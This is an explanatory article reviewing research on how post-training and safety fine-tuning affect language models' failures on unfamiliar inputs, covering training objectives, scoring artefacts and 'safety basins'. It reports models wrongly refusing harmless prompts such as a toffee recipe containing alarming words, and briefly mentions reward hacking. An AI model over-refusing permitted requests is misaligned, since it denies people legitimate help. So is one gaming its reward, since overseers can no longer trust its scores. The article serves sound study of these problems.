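# Does safety fine-tuning make off-distribution failures more abrupt?

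## What safety fine-tuning does to a model, and what lies outside its training

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training meant to make the model harmless. A developer first trains a neural network to predict text, which produces a base model, and then trains it further to follow instructions, give answers that people like and decline harmful requests. This further training, which includes safety fine-tuning, is called post-training. It produces a tuned model, which papers also call an instruct, chat or aligned model. ChatGPT and Claude both run on tuned models.

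Post-training changes how a model responds to ordinary requests. It may also change how the model fails on inputs unlike those in its training. A system that degrades gracefully gets worse gradually as its inputs become stranger, and shows signs of getting worse. Post-training, and safety training in particular, may turn this gradual decline into a sudden drop from good answers to fluent, specific and false ones. Testing this requires knowing what each stage of training rewards and which inputs it covers.

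### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average, over a very large body of text, of

−log π(next token | preceding tokens)

where π is the probability that the model gives. The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in it refers to a user. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch: training captures the statistics of text, while the person typing wants a task done. A base model may answer a question, or it may continue with five more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web.

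Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first remedy. Developers collect example prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train on these pairs with the same loss as before, usually counting only the response tokens. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of Meta models whose developers stopped collecting examples at 27,540. The same training run included both helpful answers and refusals. One example paired a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements with such a poem, and another paired a request for a brutal, swearing "roast" with a polite refusal.

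Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with scoring. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the response that people chose, y_r the one they rejected, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to maximise

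E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average reward over training prompts x and the model's own responses y. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model at the start of this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the tuned model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets its weight. Touvron and colleagues used a β of 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for their larger ones. At 0.01, a response that tuning has made a hundred times likelier carries a penalty of about 0.046 on their standardised reward scale. That is small, but the penalty grows for responses that the starting model would almost never have produced. They found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking,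 in which a model gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. The penalty also affects how varied a model's outputs remain.

Both terms are averages over the prompts in the training set, so the objective does not directly constrain what the model does on other prompts. The model's behaviour on those prompts depends on how the training generalises.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of training as shifting probability among outputs the pretrained model can already produce, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation, with no credit for near misses. One model's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, but a model that never produced the quotation before training never produced it afterwards. This limit is not absolute. On a competition mathematics problem,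 all-or-nothing reward raised a model's success rate from about 4% to 10%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%.

Two newer methods are now also used. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one, with the starting model as the reference point. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a three-phase recipe of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The institute's next family follows the same order, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, removed the usual KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage. Many of their preference pairs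 also involve no human judgement. They paired the output of a large model with that of a much smaller one and labelled the large model's output as better.

Post-training uses a small share of a model's training compute. *mSFT* (2026), a paper on mixing fine-tuning datasets, puts it at between 0.3% and 0.5% of the total for OLMo 2.

### Where refusals come from

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful, uses the same methods with different data. Touvron and colleagues did it in three parts. First, annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, together with safe responses, for the SFT stage. Second, other annotators picked the safer of the responses to hostile prompts, and their choices were used to train a separate safety reward model. Third, in context distillation, the model answered hostile prompts preceded by an instruction such as "You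 are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained on these safer answers with the instruction removed. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the model wrote one, while the final version declined and explained why.

A single run of reinforcement learning trained the model for both helpfulness and safety. The safety reward model supplied the reward when the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness reward model supplied it.

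RLHF does not always include safety training, so an effect of RLHF is not necessarily an effect of safety training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and marked the worse reply. Keeping the sets separate allowed Anthropic to train some assistants for helpfulness alone and others for both. The paper also notes that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, had no harmlessness training.

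### Off-distribution for which stage?

An input is off-distribution for a training stage when it is unlike the data used in that stage. The stage must be specified because each one uses different data. Pretraining uses documents, SFT uses prompts with model answers, preference training uses pairs of responses, and the safety portion uses hostile requests.

The result of an election held after the developer finished collecting text is absent from pretraining. But short factual questions are among the most familiar prompts for a model tuned as an assistant, so nothing in the form of a question about that election marks it as unusual. Touvron and colleagues treat a reply that 2024 lies beyond the model's knowledge cut-off as a legitimate refusal, separate from refusals on safety grounds. Declining for lack of knowledge is abstention, which differs from safety refusal because a model can be good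 at one and bad at the other.

Fine-tuning can leave out a task or format even when the model has the knowledge it requires. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to obey precise constraints on its output, many of them drawn from the IFEval benchmark. They tested it on both IFEval and IFBench, whose test constraints they had kept out of training. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 89.0 on IFEval and 47.6 on IFBench. After a longer run of reinforcement learning, the scores were 93.8 and 68.1. The gap illustrates the effect of leaving constraints out of training but may not measure it accurately, since IFBench may simply be the harder test.

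The safety data also covers only a limited range of prompts. Touvron and colleagues built a set of 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, including a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of toffee. Their model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it wrongly refused these 210 far more often. They noticed that it had particular trouble with words that are common in unsafe text, such as "bomb".

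That recipe request resembles some of the model's training data but not all of it. Pretraining covers it, because the web has plenty of recipes for the toffee, and instruction data routinely includes requests for recipes. It is odd only relative to the safety data, where an alarming word nearly always came with a harmful purpose. Other prompts, such as half a server log or a forum thread that breaks off in the middle, are ordinary in pretraining but very unlike the tidy questions used in tuning.

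Reward models also have a training distribution of their own. Bai and colleagues gave theirs a question about how American presidential elections work, with two human-written replies, and it strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong reply to one that honestly professed ignorance. They explain that the reward model had trained only on text generated by models, so a skilful human forgery probably fell outside its data. Training can also move a model's outputs outside the reward model's distribution. When Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained against one of them, the two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Touvron and colleagues dealt with the same drift by collecting new comparisons from the latest version of the model before each round of training.

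"Far from training" can therefore mean far from the pretraining data or far from the safety data. Tests that use obscure facts vary the first distance, and tests that reword harmful requests vary the second. A steep drop in performance on one kind of test is not evidence of a steep drop on the other.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate safety training

Most studies of how tuning affects failure compare a released base model with the tuned version from the same developer. This method is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it, but it can't separate the effects of safety fine-tuning from those of any other changes the developer made to the base model.

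We can see the size of the problem in Olmo 3 because Ettinger and colleagues published the data for every stage. The family has a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct branch, which answers directly. The prompt sources they list as safety data add up to the following shares.

| Stage | All prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, SFT (7B model) | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
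| Think, DPO | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, SFT | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | no such category | – |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | no such category | – |

The rest is mathematics, code, chat, science, instruction following and other material. If the tuned model fails differently from the base model on unfamiliar inputs, any of these could be the cause.

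Safety data could have a large effect even when it is a small share of the training data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers to harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench. The base model did so 39.0% of the time, and the Instruct model after SFT did so 3.0% of the time. The 110,295 safety prompts may not account for the whole drop, because the rate also fell to 10.3% in a checkpoint trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning on precise instruction following. In a related checkpoint trained on general prompts, it rose to 55.7%. Ettinger and colleagues report something similar at the larger size, where the Think model's score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6 after they extended reinforcement learning on data with no safety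 category. Training aimed at something else can therefore substantially change how often a model refuses harmful requests, even though refusal is the behaviour closest to the purpose of safety training. Latif and colleagues caution that the released checkpoints differ in both data and objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one factor.

The base model was probably trained on some refusals even before fine-tuning. In a late phase of pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instruction data (about 6% of that phase's tokens) and written-out reasoning (about 8%). Part of the instruction data came from an earlier post-training collection that included safety prompts. The Instruct branch starts from the Think branch after SFT, so even the model without visible reasoning has had reasoning training.

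If a tuned model fails more abruptly than its base model, the cause could be the safety data, the preference training, the reasoning traces or the chat format. Finding no difference would also be ambiguous, because the effects of these components can offset each other. For example, reasoning training might raise accuracy on hard inputs by as much as refusal training lowers it.

To isolate the effect of safety training, an experimenter would train two models from the same base with the same recipe except for the safety data, then test both on inputs at a known distance from the data used in each training stage. Bai and colleagues, mainly to study the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, trained some assistants for helpfulness alone and others for both. Their comparison, like later experiments that vary only the safety data, comes closer to this design than any released pair of models.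 They found the helpfulness-only models far easier to provoke into harmful replies, but this result concerns refusals, and they did not test how abruptly the models fail in other ways.

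## Three meanings of an abrupt failure, and how scoring can create a cliff

"Abrupt" can describe three changes in how a model fails as its inputs move further from its training data. Accuracy may fall steeply, with most of the loss coming over a small range of inputs. The kind of error may change from visible breakdown, such as repetition or garbled text, to confabulation, which is a fluent, specific and false answer. Or the model's confidence may stay high while its answers get worse, which removes the warning signs of failure. Each can happen without the others, so an experiment that finds one is not evidence for the rest.

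A translation model might handle every language with plenty of training text and output one repeated word for all other languages. Its accuracy would fall steeply on those other languages, but anyone could see that the output was not a translation.

The kind of error can also change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two models get the same history questions wrong, but one repeats phrases when it fails and the other gives a name and date. Their accuracy curves are identical, but only the second model's errors could fool a reader.

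Warning signs can also disappear while the errors stay the same. Two models could give the same false name and date, one with 50% confidence and the other with 95%. A program that passes low-confidence answers to a person would catch the first answer and miss the second.

The kind of error and the warning signs overlap, because garbled text is itself a warning. When a model switches to confabulation, the reader loses that warning but may still have others, such as low stated confidence, low probability on the tokens of the invented date, or a different date each time someone repeats the question.

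### The argument that tuning makes failures more abrupt

The argument has four premises:

1. Tuning narrows a model's outputs, concentrating probability on fewer responses.
2. A model with narrower outputs loses accuracy faster as inputs move away from its training data.
3. When such a model fails, it produces a fluent invention instead of breaking down visibly.
4. Its confidence no longer falls when its answers become unreliable.

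If all four hold, a tuned model's failures come suddenly, look like good answers and arrive without warning.

The training objective gives some reason to expect narrowing, since the KL penalty only partly counteracts the pull towards high-scoring responses. But it does not imply that a narrowed model loses accuracy faster. Probability may concentrate on the correct response, and a model can be monotonous in style yet accurate on strange questions. The claim about steepness therefore needs separate evidence that narrowing makes accuracy fall faster.

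Fluent invention and misplaced confidence don't depend on narrowing. If human raters prefer answers that sound sure, training on their choices could produce both problems even in a model whose outputs remain varied. Disproving the narrowing premise would therefore weaken the case for a steep fall in accuracy, but not the case for confident invention.

The argument is also about tuning in general, so applying it to safety fine-tuning requires assuming that the safety data causes these effects. That is far from obvious, because safety data would reduce made-up answers if training a model to decline harmful questions also led it to decline unanswerable ones.

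### A measure of abruptness

To compare two models for steepness, an experimenter can test both at the same increasing levels of shift, where shift means how far the inputs lie from the training data. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure rates at successive levels, then

abruptness = the largest value of fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ

This is the largest rise in the failure rate over one step. Here are two invented models, with the percentage of questions that each gets wrong:

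| Level of shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 70 | 75 |

Model B fails 29% of the time on average, compared with 38% for model A, and it does worse than A only at level 5. But its largest step is 58 points, compared with 15 for A. Someone who tested both models up to level 4 would choose B. If they extended B's latest rise of 4 points, they would expect it to fail about 16% of the time at level 5, but it actually fails 70% of the time. The average failure rate does not show this jump. B's greater abruptness does not make it the worse model, though, because a user whose questions never go past level 4 is much better off with it.

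Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used an older measure, the emergence score, to look for sudden improvements as models grow. The score is the range of a curve divided by the size of a typical step (the square root of the median squared step). Model A scores 4.7 and model B scores 17.5, which agrees with the largest-step measure. But a model that failed 5% of the time at the first five levels and 7% at the sixth would have an infinite emergence score, because its typical step is zero. Its largest step, 2 points, better reflects how much that change matters.

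The largest step depends on how far apart the levels are. If the experimenter added a level halfway between 4 and 5, and B failed 41% of the time there, its largest step would drop from 58 points to 29 without any change in the model. The largest step also depends on chance. With 100 different questions at each level and failure rates near 50%, a single step has a standard error of about 7 points, and taking the largest of several steps tends to select one that chance has exaggerated. Chance could easily explain a difference between largest steps of 15 and 20 points, but not one between 15 and 58.

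### How scoring can create a cliff

Even a well-measured step can come from the scoring. Suppose a 20-token answer earns credit only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the answer earns credit with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
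| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |

Accuracy per token declines gently, by 4 points and then by 5, but the share of correct answers falls by 46 points and then by 24. When per-token accuracy is high, a small drop in it compounds across the tokens into a large drop in the share of correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues used this arithmetic to question reports that abilities appear suddenly in larger models. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance jumped with model size when they required every digit to be right, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. They concede that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation matched the general shape of the results.

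Multiple-choice scoring can have the same effect. On a question with two options, the model gets full marks if it puts more probability on the right one, so a slide from 51% to 49% turns a pass into a fail. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probability and the truth, rises only from 0.24 to 0.26. Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice grading and exact matching accounted for more than 92% of the sudden abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

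That work studied model size, but the same arithmetic applies when inputs get stranger, because it needs only a change in accuracy per token. It can also distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Suppose accuracy per token falls from 0.99 to 0.95 in both. A 5-token answer goes from 95% correct to 77%, while a 20-token answer goes from 82% to 36%. If the tuned model writes longer calculations in which every token must be correct, it will look more abrupt even though accuracy per token fell by the same amount in both models.

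A cliff that comes from scoring can still matter to the user. If a 20-token computer program has one wrong token, it may not run, and then the 19 correct tokens are of no use. But because scoring can produce a cliff, a steep curve is not enough to conclude that something changed suddenly inside the model. A finer score might also have revealed the decline earlier.

Some sudden changes still appear under continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random training seed. It scores addition models by their worst loss on any single token, a continuous measure, and the results still fall into separate clusters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment that mixed synthetic biographies into web text. Models began to learn the facts suddenly at a certain size and at a certain proportion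 of biographies, and the jumps also appeared in the loss on held-out text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. These results concern training and scale, so they don't show that strange inputs make networks change suddenly.

One way to check for the artefact is to predict the success rate for a whole task from the rates for its parts, then compare it with the measured rate. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of a coding agent that must make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Multiplying those rates gives a predicted success rate of 41% for all four. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides accumulated ordinary errors is probably contributing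 to the failures, though the gap does not identify the cause.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found such an excess. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one by one. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. If accuracy per step had stayed constant at p, the chance of an error-free run of t steps would have been pᵗ, but accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier part of the conversation to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more often the models erred at step 100. Even with no earlier mistakes, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length also did some harm. Earlier mistakes did not affect models trained to reason before answering, so post-training appears to have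 made the decline gentler in this case.

### Safety basins and capability basins

The scoring problem bears on a well-known claim that safety has a cliff edge. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four tuned models in steps along a random direction, scaled so that a distance of 0.5 meant adding noise half as large as each layer's own weights. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and counted how many it answered without using a refusal phrase.

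Near the original weights, the models kept refusing. Further out they stopped, and the change was "as steep as a step function". Peng and colleagues used the term "safety basin" for the region where the models kept refusing. They found a similar shape with a different set of harmful requests, and again when they scored the answers with a separate model, LLaMAGuard 2, instead of the phrase count.

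*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes "step-function collapse" at the edge of the basin, "with minimal graceful degradation". This restates the earlier finding without testing the edge again. The paper's experiments rely mainly on VISAGE, a score that averages the safety margin over many noisy copies of a model. Like the average failure rates of models A and B, this average cannot distinguish a sudden edge from a gradual one.

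Peng and colleagues' sample outputs from Llama 2's chat model show why the kind of error needs separate attention. At a distance of −0.25 along one direction, the model correctly added up a start-up's spending, but it also began a fluent guide to creating and distributing viruses. At 0.25, it refused the virus request and wrongly called the spending question unclear. At −0.5 and 0.5, it answered both requests with gibberish. Counting refusal phrases scores the fluent guide and the gibberish the same, though only the guide could help an attacker. The model's text stayed fluent up to a distance of about 0.4, so the loss of refusals was not just a general breakdown of language.

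Peng and colleagues also tested the same model's knowledge of algebra, American history and foreign policy. Its performance in these subjects declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. If that were right, it would be good evidence that safety training produces a brittleness that other abilities lack.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added noise to tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and scored each answer as a pass or a fail. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they found basins for mathematics, coding and basic ability as well as for safety. When they scored a Qwen model by likelihood, meaning the probability it gave to the correct text, the surface was smooth. They attribute the disagreement to scoring, because Peng and colleagues had used likelihood scores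 for knowledge but pass-or-fail scores for refusals. At least part of the contrast between safety and capability therefore came from scoring them differently.

Their coding results also show how much the apparent abruptness of a failure depends on the spacing of measurements. The Qwen model solved 88% of the problems with its original weights and 80% with noise of standard deviation 0.003 on each weight. Its score then fell quickly, but over several steps. As the noise rose in six steps of 0.0005, the score went to 74, 74, 54, 45, 11 and 0%. The largest drop between consecutive measurements was 34 points, but it would have been 45 if they had measured only every other point.

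Chen and colleagues argue that thresholding is not the whole explanation. They asked the Qwen model and nine noisy copies of it for a plan to hack a government database. They always took the most probable next token, so any difference in the text had to come from the noise. All the copies refused, but in different words, so the noise was strong enough to change which token was most probable. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the meaning of the answer stays stable when the wording changes.

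This evidence is thin because it comes from one prompt and covers only the inside of the basin, where refusals hold, not the edge, where they stop. The model's overall tendency to refuse could have been weakening steadily while refusal remained the most likely response. The average across the 80 requests in the safety test is better evidence that the edge is more than an artefact. If the requests had flipped from refusal to compliance at widely different distances, the average would have fallen gradually, even with pass-or-fail scoring. It fell steeply, which means that many requests flipped at about the same distance. They may have done so because they are similar, which a more varied test set could check.

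Neither result shows that tuning made the edges sharper. Chen and colleagues compared basins only in instruct and chat versions of the released models, reasoning that base models cannot hold a conversation and so cannot take the tests. They did find that model size matters. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

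How far a model's weights can move before it fails also depends on the direction, so distance alone can be a poor guide to whether it will fail. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead of choosing one at random, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety survived large movements along the line between a base model's weights and those of its tuned version, but fell quickly along directions that came from training on harmful examples.

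Changing a model's weights also differs from changing its inputs. Noise in the weights disturbs everything the model does at once, whereas a question about an obscure election leaves the weights alone and tests one piece of knowledge. Chen and colleagues partly connect the two. A language model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and a small change to that layer's weights can have the same effect as a small change to the input, so a model that tolerates one should tolerate the other. But they call this analysis heuristic, and it covers only substitutions between tokens with very similar numbers, such as the same word with and without a leading space. An unfamiliar topic, a rare language or a half-finished server log is a much larger change. Finding out whether accuracy drops abruptly on such inputs requires experiments that vary the inputs themselves.

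## Does accuracy fall faster after tuning?

A tuned model can score higher than its base model on every unfamiliar input and still lose accuracy faster as the inputs get stranger. Suppose a tuned model drops from 90% to 70% when the questions change, while its base model drops from 50% to 45%. The tuned model is more accurate throughout, but its accuracy falls four times as far. The claim that tuning makes failures more abrupt is about how fast accuracy falls, but most experiments mainly report how high it is.

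Slope also depends on whether one measures the loss in points or as a share of the starting score. The first model loses four times as many points as the second, but only about twice the share (22% against 10%). A model that starts near zero has few points to lose, however badly it handles off-distribution inputs. Base models often start low because they do not follow the test's format, so measuring in points can make them look steadier than they are.

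### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of how the stages of tuning affect performance on unfamiliar inputs. It compared three systems built on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta. The first was tuned with SFT alone, and the second with SFT followed by RLHF. The third, best-of-16, sampled 16 responses from the SFT model and used the reward model to choose one. Because best-of-16 uses the reward model without changing the language model's weights, it helps show whether an effect comes from the reward model or from reinforcement learning.

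They tested two tasks. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they used models trained on machine-generated instructions and tested them on similar instructions and on two unfamiliar sets, AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions. AlpacaEval collects instructions from several other datasets. Each prompt in Sequential Instructions asks for several steps, often with each building on the last. GPT-4 judged whether each response was better than a reference answer. The generalisation gap is the win rate on the familiar test minus the win rate on the unfamiliar one, so it measures the slope over a single step from familiar to unfamiliar data.

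RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set. Its score dropped about as much as SFT's on news articles and AlpacaEval, but much less on Sequential Instructions. When GPT-4 compared the two models' responses directly, RLHF's win rate against SFT also rose by about 3.5 points between the familiar test and AlpacaEval. Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly as the shift grows, though on the easier shifts they found it generalised about as well or slightly worse. They also trained five sizes of OPT, another Meta model family, on summarisation. At the largest size, RLHF again scored higher than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar posts.

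The finding that RLHF's advantage grows with the shift rests on very few test sets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each test set was to the SFT training prompts. AlpacaEval was less similar, while Sequential Instructions differed mainly in difficulty. RLHF's clearest advantage may therefore be on hard tasks rather than unfamiliar ones.

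Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were far more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted each other, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF. A stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and variety. RLHF therefore made the outputs less varied without making performance fall faster, which counts against the premise that less variety steepens the decline.

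These results compare RLHF with SFT, not with the base model. If SFT had already made the decline steeper, both models would show that change, and comparing them would not reveal it. The models were also trained to summarise and follow instructions, not for safety.

Janiak and colleagues ran a similar experiment with safety data added. They started from a LLaMA model that had been through SFT on general instructions only, then trained copies of it on a mixture of general and safety preferences using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used for RLHF. The other three do not use a separate reward model. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, and ORPO combines preference training with an SFT loss.

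A larger language model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference. The first two columns of figures below show how many percentage points that score fell from familiar instructions to each unfamiliar set. The last three show the percentage of harmful requests each model answered, first on requests like those in the safety data and then on two other sets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

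| Training | Fall in factuality, AlpacaEval | Fall in factuality, Sequential Instructions | Harmful answers, familiar set | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 14.1 | 0.3 | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| PPO | 17.3 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 14.6 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| KTO | 12.5 | −5.6 | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 16.0 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

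With nearly deterministic sampling, the drop on AlpacaEval for every model trained with safety data was within about 3 points of the SFT model's. With more random sampling, the PPO model lost 18.8 points and the SFT model 13.5, the largest gap where PPO did worse. The judge agreed with human annotators on factuality only 78% of the time, so differences this small are weak evidence. Janiak and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises worst on factuality, but the gaps don't show that its factuality falls fastest, since the SFT model lost less on AlpacaEval than three of the other four models.

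Refusals differed far more. The models trained with PPO and DPO answered at most 18% of the harmful requests in any set, while the ORPO model answered 7% of the familiar requests and 50% of those in DataAdvisor. All four preference-trained models had the same safety data, so the training method had a large effect on how well refusals carried over to new requests. The table can't isolate the effect of the safety data, because the SFT model had neither safety data nor preference training.

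### Where base models score higher

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The tests included GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems. For the unfamiliar domain, they used MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations such as dosages and risk scores.

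With no worked examples in the prompt, six of the eight base models beat their tuned versions on MedCalc. Kimi-K2, the largest model, scored 76.2% before tuning and 70.1% after. Two small models had the largest gaps. Base Llama 3 3B scored 62.1% against 28.9% for the tuned version, and base SmolLM 3B scored 61.9% against 39.3%. But these two base models have identical scores in six of the seven question categories, which is unlikely to happen by chance, so at least one of the rows of results may be an error. Without these two pairs, base models lead in four of the remaining six.

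The result looks like evidence that tuning makes models fail in unfamiliar domains. But the base models were also ahead on GSM8K when the prompt contained no examples, and there the lead was sometimes larger. Subtracting the reported gaps from the base models' GSM8K scores gives the tuned models' scores for the two largest gaps:

| Model | GSM8K | MedCalc | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 91% | 52% | −39 |
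| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 58% | 45% | −13 |
| Kimi-K2, base | 99% | 76% | −23 |
| Kimi-K2, tuned | 68% | 70% | +2 |

In both pairs, the base model is more accurate, but its accuracy falls more steeply. The tuned models did badly on GSM8K before the domain changed, so the change of domain cannot explain their lower accuracy there. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the tuned Llama model to 91.5% on GSM8K, compared with 95.4% for its base version. The tuned model could evidently do the mathematics, so something about the form of the prompt or the answer probably caused most of the gap.

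On MedCalc, every base model except the smallest still scored higher than its tuned version when the prompt included one example. Adding examples raised the score of Kimi-K2's base version from 76.2% to 89.4% but lowered that of SmolLM's from 61.9% to 44.8%.

All of these scores are pass@20, which counts a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

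pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly scores 88% on this measure, although a user who asked once would get a wrong answer 90% of the time. A model that always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and fails the rest scores only 60%. The measure therefore rewards variety in answers, which RLHF tends to reduce. It suits settings where a program can check 20 answers and keep the correct one, but it is a poor guide to how reliable a single answer is.

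Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two kinds of model differently. They started each of a base model's 20 attempts with a different one of the most probable first tokens, then always chose the most probable next token. For tuned models they used ordinary random sampling, which can produce much the same answer 20 times. Some of the base models' lead may therefore come from the sampling method, and the researchers make no claim about which part of tuning, if any, caused it.

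Tuned models also show large drops in accuracy on their other robustness test, which alters competition problems so that a memorised method no longer works. Llama 3 70B's tuned version fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. Without the base model's drop for comparison, we can't tell whether tuning made the fall steeper. The choice of grading program adds further uncertainty. On the original problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another, because the programs accept different ways of writing a mathematical answer.

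### Typing errors and reworded prompts

Researchers can add typos in steps more easily than they can change the subject in steps. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine base models and their tuned versions from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. They wrote a program that adds human-like typos in 12 languages, for example by replacing a letter with its neighbour on that language's keyboard. They set the number of typos to 0, 10, 40 or 70% of the number of words. They left numbers and task instructions intact, so the typos could not change the right answer to a maths problem.

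Tuned models generally started with higher accuracy but often lost at least as many points as their base versions at the 10% and 40% rates. On mathematics problems, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at the 40% rate. This is the best evidence for a steeper decline after tuning among the experiments that directly compare base and tuned models.

The evidence that accuracy falls faster after tuning is weaker than it first appears, because the tuned models had more points to lose. A model that falls from 48% to 33% loses 15 points, or 31% of its starting score. A base model that fell from 30% to 20% would lose only 10 points, but that is 33% of its starting score. Zhao and colleagues describe the tuned models as equally brittle under typos and conclude that tuning raises performance without improving robustness.

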